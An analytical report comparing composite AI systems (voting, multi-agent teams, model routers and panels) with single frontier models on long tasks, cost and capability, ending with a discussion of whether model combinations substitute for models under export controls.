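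Larger models in both families lasted for more turns. Combining parallel outputs from one model did not reproduce that gain, which counts against the idea that several small models can replace a large one on long tasks. In a related test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Majority voting extended the length only marginally, roughly as one would expect when the vote compares only final totals, after the errors have built up.

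These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task that a calculator does perfectly, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that such failures are mostly slips in execution. It gave models an algorithm for a long puzzle and shuffled the labels so that the models couldn't rely on a memorized solution. The decline in accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning. This is encouraging for composite systems because voting is good at removing small random errors if it can catch them one at a time.

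### The million-step Towers of Hanoi

The puzzle was a version of the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), researchers at Apple found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

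*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. MAKER used only GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that was well below the frontier.

MAKER makes separate calls for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy that determines the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the model has no earlier mistakes to repeat.

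For each move, the system collects replies until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right reply wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 99 percent and a lead of three votes, the system makes a wrong move about once in a million steps, which gives it only a 34 percent chance of finishing this puzzle. A lead of four raises the chance to 99 percent. The lead that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per step than short ones. GPT-4.1-mini's normal replies were wrong only about once in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

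MAKER also discards replies that run past 750 tokens or break the required format. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to around 10 percent, because the model's reasoning had often become muddled and repetitive. Such replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but discarding suspect replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, where voting can fail.

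On one step, which needed 18 votes, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes read a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. Two of the published replies make the same wrong move but record the resulting position differently. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move and made it easier for the right answer to win.

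The run took more than 3.1 million calls, because every step needed at least three votes. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. With a more expensive reasoning model, the whole run would have cost more even if the model had never made a mistake.

Splitting the task into single moves is essential to keeping the cost down. If each call covers m moves, two votes agree only when all m moves match, and the cost rises by a factor of about 1 / p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99 percent accuracy, the whole task costs 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

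This is the strongest case for composite systems on long tasks, but people did much of the work in advance. They supplied the strategy, decided what counts as a step, and chose a task whose complete state fits into three short lists. Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a single agent could not have solved the problem. That is true only if the agent has to write out every move itself, because frontier models can write a short program that solves the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this and reasonably argue that the puzzle is still a good test of reliability.

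In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER also did the planning. Calls to GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system was 100 percent accurate at multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95 percent accurate with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards less orderly tasks, but multiplication has one right answer and an obvious way to divide the work.

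### A short puzzle that defeats voting

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried a similar approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a line. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the prompt again contained the full strategy. With a separate call for each move, OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond n = 11, which takes only 143 moves, and voting on each move did not fix the problem.

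The reason is that o4-mini's errors fell on a few particular moves. It got most moves right almost every time, but in the longer puzzles it got some wrong more than half the time. The newer GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at n = 15. On the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every move for puzzles of up to 12 disks.

Average accuracy does not show whether a model's errors are random or recur at the same step. Suppose a model always gets the first 99 moves of a task right and the hundredth wrong. Its accuracy per step is 99 percent, the same as in the example where voting raised the chance of success to 97 percent, but it will never finish the task, however many votes are taken.

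Pushkin and Abbé's own method lets the model look ahead. The system first takes several votes on the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they don't, the system generates sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on which move those sequences make at the disputed step. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, and the model may detect this and correct the move. With this method o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves. The remaining weakness is that the system doesn't look ahead when all the votes agree on a wrong move.

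Their results also suggest that cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces is not always best. On the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves in each reply and then restart from the new position. It tended to get a hard move right if it had just made an easier one correctly, but failed when the hard move came first. Very small steps may suit weaker models better than stronger ones.

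Largely different moves were hard for different models, which is somewhat encouraging for mixed pools. If three models never shared a hard move, at least two of them would be reliable at every step and could outvote the third. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models for this reason, but their main experiments use one model at a time. The hard steps of real tasks may overlap more between models, because researchers have found that models' errors on ordinary questions are strongly correlated.

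### Teams of agents on parallel and sequential work

Puzzles are easy to score, but they don't test searching, using tools or reacting to surprises. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks that test these skills. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, and built each team from copies of one model.

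The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their results. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total budget of working rounds as the single agent, so each member had fewer rounds.

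| Benchmark | Work | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

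The percentages are changes relative to a single agent. On Finance Agent, the average score rose from 34.9 percent for a single agent to 63.1 percent for a centralized team. On PlanCraft, it fell from 56.8 percent for a single agent to 34.6 percent for the best kind of team and 17.0 percent for the worst.

Records of individual runs help explain the contrast. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory filings while others search other sources, and none of them has to wait. A PlanCraft task is a short chain of dependent actions. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used part of the budget.

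The fixed budget probably exaggerates the losses, since a user who cared only about quality could give every agent a full set of rounds. But it is a fair test of whether a team makes better use of the same resources. On software bugs and command-line tasks, which are closer to paid long-horizon work, teams mostly did not. Each model attempted only 20 tasks on each of those two benchmarks, so the smaller differences there mean little.

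Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of tokens in the agents' records. The share of tasks that fail rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams also look particularly weak in this comparison because the program joins their results without a vote or any other check.

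Kim and colleagues also find that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. If that holds generally, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. But the study used only six benchmarks, and PlanCraft combined a high single-agent score with sequential work, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Workbench is an exception to the 45 percent pattern, since a single agent scored 62.9 percent and a decentralized team scored 66.4 percent. Their statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-out configurations.

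Each team used copies of one model, so the study doesn't show what happens when models with different strengths share a task. It also measures the loss from coordination, which a mixed team has to make up before variety gives it any net benefit.

### Switching models during a task

A composite system can avoid some of that problem by keeping one agent in charge at a time and changing the model behind it. Plain Fugu can change models at every turn. In June, its choices helped a little on command-line tasks, but on software bugs they made results worse, or at least were not the right ones.

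Switching also requires the system to keep track of calls. In Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra, any worker can run a command or open a file, and the result may come back after other workers have acted. The system therefore records which worker made each call and that worker's place in the plan, so that the result goes to the right worker.

A model that takes over a task partway through also inherits the earlier errors. In the running-total experiment, models that did not reason became less accurate after reading wrong totals that the researchers had written, so another model's mistakes would probably have a similar effect. A reasoning model should be safer to hand the task to, since past errors did not make it commit new ones. But it would still add the next number to a wrong total unless it went back and checked.

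### Fugu-Ultra's 123 experiments

The longest published test of a Fugu model is AutoResearch, a task devised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, keeps the edit if the result improves, and tries again. Sakana AI ran each system for 123 experiments, which took about 14 hours, and repeated the process with three random seeds. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts new text, so lower is better. Sakana AI compared the Fugu model with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it labels A, B and C without revealing which is which.

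| System | Average of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 ± 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 ± 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 ± 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 ± 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra came first, but its lead over Model C was only 0.0007. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0013, so the lead could easily be chance. Its lead over Model A is more convincing. Sakana AI says that Fugu-Ultra improved both peak performance and consistency, but Model C's results varied less than Fugu-Ultra's.

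All the systems had the same computing budget for training the small model, but that budget does not cover calls to the large models. Fugu-Ultra can call several large models, while each rival uses only itself. The result is therefore roughly a tie between a pool of frontier models and a single frontier model, and the pool probably used more computation.

Mistakes also do less harm in AutoResearch than in most long tasks, because each experiment ends with a measured score and the agent discards any edit that makes the score worse. A bad idea wastes a few minutes but does not damage the next attempt, so errors don't build up as they would in a large software project or a legal case.

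Long tasks also require a system to find details in a long record. On MRCRv2, which tests whether a model can retrieve specific items from a very long text, Fugu-Ultra scored 93.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8. Plain Fugu scored only 86.6, although it could have sent every question to GPT-5.5. On a second test, which requires reasoning over long documents, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 74.3. Combining models does not seem to improve recall, and choosing the wrong model can lower the score considerably.

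### METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index

Thomas concedes a limit of OpenRouter's Fusion tests: "DRACO also doesn't include long-horizon tasks, which is where Fable shines." He also says that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for a coding model, and recommends letting one model do the routine coding and consult the panel on occasional hard questions, such as how to structure a program. That seems sensible because one model keeps the full record of the task, but that model must still be able to carry out the long task.

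The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, while the earlier METR estimate cited by Sinha and colleagues was seven months.

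The formula for task length gives a rough estimate of how low a cheaper model's error rate would have to be for it to catch up. If each minute of human work counts as one step, a one-hour horizon corresponds to an error rate of about 1.15 percent per step, and a 27-hour horizon to about 0.04 percent. A majority vote among three independent calls on every step would cut the 1.15 percent rate to about 0.04 percent. In theory, this could extend the one-hour horizon to about 29 hours.

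Nobody appears to have done this. METR's tasks don't come with a strategy that specifies what to do each minute, and two programmers' edits after the same minute rarely match closely enough to count as the same vote. Checking the finished result is easier, but by then the errors have built up. The calculation shows how much composites could gain if someone found a good way to divide and compare ordinary work.

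The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

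No composite of smaller models appears to have a published score on the Remote Labor Index or on METR's time horizons. Sakana AI's June table includes neither. Judging by the scores for single models, it would be hard to match Fable 5.2 just by choosing between weaker models. With one attempt each from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, even an oracle choosing between them could reach at most about 42 percent, and only if the two models never succeeded on the same project. To match Fable 5.2, a composite of these models would almost certainly need either repeated attempts with a reliable way to judge them, or a way for the models to finish projects together that neither can finish alone.

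## Comparisons at equal cost and ensembles of the frontier model itself

A panel that makes four calls per question does four times the work of a single call, so beating that call proves little. A fairer comparison gives a single model the same budget to use on longer reasoning or three more attempts. Many of the composites described so far were never tested this way.

A comparison can fix the budget in tokens, money or time, and the choice changes the result. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). The still smaller GPT-6 Luna is priced at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). If prompts and answers have the same length, one call to Astra costs as much as four calls to Sol or 80 to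 Luna. A fixed money budget therefore helps cheap models far more than a fixed token budget does. A fixed time budget helps panels of models, because their members can run in parallel.

### One agent against five kinds of team

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes before its answer. A team had to divide this budget among its members, while a single agent could use all of it on one line of reasoning. Each question required several linked facts, such as who directed a certain film and where that person was born. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and built each team from copies of one model.

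In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and workers solved them in order. Another team solved separate parts of the question in parallel. The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the four models and two question sets.

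| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel parts | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat the best team by three points. With 10,000 tokens, three of the teams scored almost as high as the single agent. The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence in their favor, because the models could hardly reason within that limit.

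Single agents and teams had the same token cap but used different amounts of it. On one of the two sets, with a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible thinking as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. Even so, the single agent scored higher, 33.1 percent to 28.7. The team considered twice as many people, places and other names per question, which helped it answer 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. But it missed 124 questions that the single agent got right, often because it drifted from what the question asked.

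Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the same set, debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Under the same caps, prompting the single agent to compare possible readings of the question before answering recovered, on average, a little over half of that lead. So debate helped this model partly by making it use the budget it already had.

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. If C is everything the single agent can read, M is the messages that a team passes on and Y is the right answer, then

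I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more evidence about the answer than the text it summarises. This is true, but it describes a perfect reader. A model's notes to itself can't add evidence to the question either, and writing them plainly helps. A second model may also know facts that are neither in the text nor in the first model, which is the usual reason for mixing models.

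The theory allows a team to beat a single agent that reads the text poorly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in practice, never put the team ahead.

### Debate against a plain vote

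A simpler control for debate is a vote among the same number of independent answers from the same model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used this control with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics, 6.6 points on MMLU and 5.7 points on common-sense questions, but they had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples.

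Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debaters reread a growing transcript in every round, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. A comparison that matches only the number of generated tokens therefore still favors debate.

Other studies also found that debate adds little when all the agents are copies of the same model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 percent on hard MMLU questions when each revised its own answer alone, and 60.7 percent when they debated. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested open models with the same compute limit for each method. Debate did slightly better than voting on average, since many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

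Debate may work better in mixed teams. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of copies of the same model.

### When the advantage of a team survives

The best case for paying for a second model is that another sample from the first one adds so little. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) makes this case for forecasting, where each model gives the probability of an event and the system averages them. With squared errors, a standard identity holds:

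error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members

Suppose one model gives an event a 90 percent chance, another gives it 50 percent, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 away from their mean of 70 percent, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.04. The squared error of the mean forecast is 0.09, which is the average error minus the spread. Two nearly identical forecasts would have almost no spread, so adding the second would barely reduce the error.

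On questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, the strongest frontier models made tightly correlated predictions. Predictions from Grok 4 and a fine-tuned open model were less correlated with the rest, which made these two models more useful additions to an ensemble than their individual skill would suggest. Josef Chen also found a benefit from combining different models, as votes among similarly accurate models beat repeated samples of the best one.

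However, the identity guarantees an improvement only over the average member. In the example, the better forecaster alone had an error of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the pair.

On medical questions, improving on an ensemble's best member can be expensive. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models scored 88.0 percent, while the best single model scored 88.3 percent at about a tenth of the cost. The best committee of four scored 89.4 percent at 3.1 times the single model's cost, so each extra correct answer cost about as much as 190 ordinary answers from that model. Even this comparison favors the committee, because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores.

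Teams also keep their advantage on work that splits into parallel parts. On financial analysis, Kim and colleagues found gains of up to 80.8 percent with equal limits on working rounds. Equal limits again did not mean equal costs. They measured a coordination overhead of 58 percent for independent teams, 285 percent for centralized ones and 515 percent for hybrids. If the 285 percent applied to the financial tasks and translated directly into money, the centralized team would have cost 3.85 times as much for 1.8 times as many correct answers, which may still be worthwhile for an analyst who would otherwise get a wrong answer.

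### Judges, slow members and lost caches

The price of the drafts is only part of the price of a panel. Suppose a question has 2,000 tokens and every full answer has 3,000. Three copies of GPT-6.2 Sol write drafts, another call compares them in 1,000 tokens of notes, and a last call reads everything and writes the final answer. At November 2026 prices, without any discounts:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
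|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sol drafts | 6,000 | 9,000 | 10.2 cents |
| Sol as judge | 11,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 cents |
| Sol as synthesizer | 12,000 | 3,000 | 5.4 cents |
| Whole panel | 29,000 | 13,000 | 18.8 cents |
| One answer from GPT-6.2 Astra | 2,000 | 3,000 | 13.6 cents |

The drafts alone cost less than Astra, but with the judge and synthesizer the panel costs 38 percent more. With Astra as the synthesizer, the total rises to 35 cents, or 2.6 times the price of asking Astra alone. A panel made entirely of GPT-6 Luna would cost just under one cent. A panel can therefore be much cheaper than a frontier model, but only if its members are far cheaper, which makes the panel less likely to be good enough.

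A panel also has to wait for its slowest member, as *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out. If one call in twenty takes more than a minute, at least one of three parallel drafts will take more than a minute 14 percent of the time, and the judge can't start until all three finish.

Switching models during a long task adds another cost. Providers cache the calculations a model has already made for the earlier part of a conversation and charge much less to reuse them, but another model can't use that cache. With 100,000 tokens of history, Astra's next turn costs 4 cents for the history at its cached price of $0.40 per million tokens. If a router sends that turn to Sol instead, Sol has to process the history from scratch for 20 cents, five times as much, even though its list price is a quarter of Astra's. Going back to Astra after its cache has expired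 costs 80 cents for the history.

Switching once from Astra to Sol can still save money, though switching back and forth can easily cost more than it saves. Cached text on Sol costs about $0.10 per million tokens if Sol keeps its predecessor's 95 percent discount, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). With 1,000 tokens of output per turn, moving to Sol would then be cheaper than staying with Astra if the task lasts at least four more turns.

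### Andrew Trask's case for networks of models

The boldest case for composite systems comes from Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In June 2026, just after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, he argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that a network of models will always beat any one of them.

His first premise is that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when a system combines the models' outputs with suitable weights. He says this works even with several trained versions of one model, and that it once raised scores so reliably that research conferences banned it. His second premise, which he calls the Hydra effect, is that any stronger model a company releases can join the network and make it stronger. He expects costs to fall because a router, like a library index, can direct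 each question to the small part of the world's models that it needs. He concedes that a panel takes longer to start answering, but says the text then arrives at the usual speed.

Trask relies mainly on OpenRouter's Fusion scores as evidence. He also reports that in his own experiments six months earlier, a combination of frontier models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

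The Fusion panels that most clearly beat Fable 5 included two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked them first and second among the models available that week. Trask's description of the panels as networks of "smaller AI models" is therefore misleading.

Trask's claim about cost is also doubtful. He writes that the cheapest route to Fable-level performance is almost any combination of GPT and Opus, including Opus with itself. On Artificial Analysis's own tasks, Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task and Fable 5 cost $3.25, so two runs of Opus would have cost $3.56 before adding the cost of a synthesizer. Costs on DRACO may have been different. OpenRouter did estimate that its budget panel cost half as much as Fable 5, but that panel drafted with much cheaper models.

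The argument about cancelling errors is right in principle, but the gains are much smaller than it implies, because errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, and the errors of current models mostly aren't. An ensemble with ideal weights can't do worse than its best member, since it could give that member all the weight. But the ensemble's builder has to find those weights, and the gain over the best member can be close to zero, as it was for the twelve medical models.

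The Hydra effect is harder to dispute, because a system that may call the best model can always equal it by forwarding every question. This makes it hard for a company to stay ahead of everyone who can buy its model, but the network then depends on that company. The effect gives no reason to think that a pool without the best model could match it, and the pool lacked that model in June, when Fable 5 was unavailable.

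### The frontier model as its own ensemble

A frontier model's developer can use any method on it that outsiders can. Opus fused with itself gained 6.7 points on DRACO, and Trask's own example of fusing Opus with itself shows that the method doesn't need a network. A fair test of his claim would compare the panels with Fable 5 fused with itself, but OpenRouter didn't publish that score.

One of its results does favour Trask. Fable 5 alone led Opus 4.8 alone by 6.5 points, but the lead shrank to 1.4 points when each was combined with GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the Fable scores leave out the blocked tasks, but it suggests that a panel can make up much of the difference between two strong models, at least on research reports.

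Developers have sold models that reason in parallel since 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores several lines of thought at once before it answers. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same problem and compares their work, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro also uses parallel computation. Each is sold as a single model at a higher price than the ordinary version, and would be a more suitable baseline for an ensemble of other models.

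Effort settings have a similar effect without parallel calls. When Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum. Because the price of one answer can vary almost eightfold, a claim that a panel beats a model at the same price means little unless it states the model's effort setting.

Providers could also refuse to take part. A reader of Trask's post asked what would happen if the companies behind closed models prohibited blending, and whether open models could keep up if those companies also stopped others from training on their outputs. A ban would be easiest to enforce against large services that advertise their panels, and much harder against a customer who sends ordinary questions to two companies and compares the answers. Providers also have a reason to tolerate panels, since customers who use them buy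 several answers where they might have bought one. But if panels began to take away a company's best customers, it could quickly stop tolerating them, and Trask's post doesn't address this.

### Cheaper single models catch up too

A composite that matches a frontier model at half the price also competes with every cheaper single model released later. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

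At a decline of 47 percent per quarter, the price of reaching a given score halves in a little over three months. The price falls fastest, at 66 percent per quarter, just after a model first reaches that score, which is also when a panel that matches the frontier looks most attractive. At that faster rate, a panel that costs half as much as a frontier model loses its price advantage to an average new single model in about two months.

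These rates are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold per year, depending on the benchmark and level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use. One of their readers adds that some of the fall may reflect companies selling at a loss.

Cheaper systems came close to Fable 5's scores even faster than the average suggests. In June, OpenRouter's budget panel came within a point of it on DRACO at half the cost. By 9 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), the single model GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Fable 5 on its broad Intelligence Index at about a third of the cost. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5, at $0.94 per task compared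 with Fable 5's $2.75. The benchmarks are different, so this doesn't prove that either model would have beaten the panel on DRACO. But within weeks, someone who built a panel in June to save money had the simpler option of using a single cheaper model.

The same thing happened to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and which cost $3.26 per task on the index. A panel that matched it at half the cost would have cost $1.63 per task. By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower at $0.72 per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of its cost per task, or roughly $0.50.

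By then GPT-6 Astra was no longer the frontier model: GPT-6.2 Astra was five points ahead of it, and Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of both. A match on an average score can also hide a weakness. GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than GPT-6.1 Sol on the company's coding index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Both cautions apply to composites, which are usually claimed to match one model on one set of tests.

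*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. The argument is weaker against composites than against open models alone, because a composite can adopt the cheaper models as soon as they come out. Sol's price halved between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and so did the price of any panel that switched. But the panel's builder has to test the new members, retrain any router and check that the panel still beats its best member, while a customer of a single model only has to change the model name in the request.

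## Whether combining models gets round rules aimed at single models

Most rules for advanced AI apply to single models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets a threshold of 10^26. Other rules name specific models. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A composite system can fall outside both kinds of rule, because its members were trained separately and an order against one model doesn't cover the others.

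This matters in practice only if three conditions hold. The rule must not cover any model in the pool, since otherwise the combination still depends on a restricted model. The combination must reach the capability the rule is about, which may have little to do with exam questions or research reports. And it must be cheaper or easier than complying with the rule, waiting for it to end, or using another single model.

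### Nineteen days without Fable 5

OpenRouter published its first Fusion scores on 29 May 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched both models off. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access.

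Anthropic shut out its American customers too, probably because it couldn't tell which customers were foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

Around the time of the shutdown, OpenRouter published a second set of Fusion scores, which included Fable 5. Trask wrote that the US government had banned Fable and that within 24 hours people could get better-than-Fable quality through OpenRouter. He concluded that governments can no longer control the frontier, and that a country that cuts itself off from the worldwide network of models will fall behind. OpenRouter was more careful, with Thomas saying on 14 June that Fusion was not a drop-in replacement for Fable. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding security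 flaws, told customers that the defensive capability they feared losing was "never locked inside Mythos in the first place".

On 22 June Sakana AI launched Fugu, which it advertised as frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The company cited the Anthropic case as proof that access to a model can disappear overnight, and promised that Fugu would route around any provider that restricted access.

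The controls ended on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to take steps to make Fable 5's hacking abilities harder to misuse. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's notice that it would start restoring access on 1 July.

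Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. No official appears to have commented publicly on Fusion or Fugu. The reported reasons for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's safeguards, and there is no sign that the availability of substitutes played a part.

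### Fusion and Fugu as substitutes

The order limited which customers Anthropic could serve with two models. A customer in Tokyo who moved from Fable 5 to Fugu didn't break any rule, so "substitution" describes what happened in June better than "evasion".

The Commerce Department had not restricted any of the substitutes, which were Fugu-Ultra's three named workers. But all three were frontier models from American companies, and the department could presumably have sent similar letters about them. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) makes the same objection to Sakana AI's talk of sovereignty, because Fugu has fewer models to choose from if several top providers restrict access at once.

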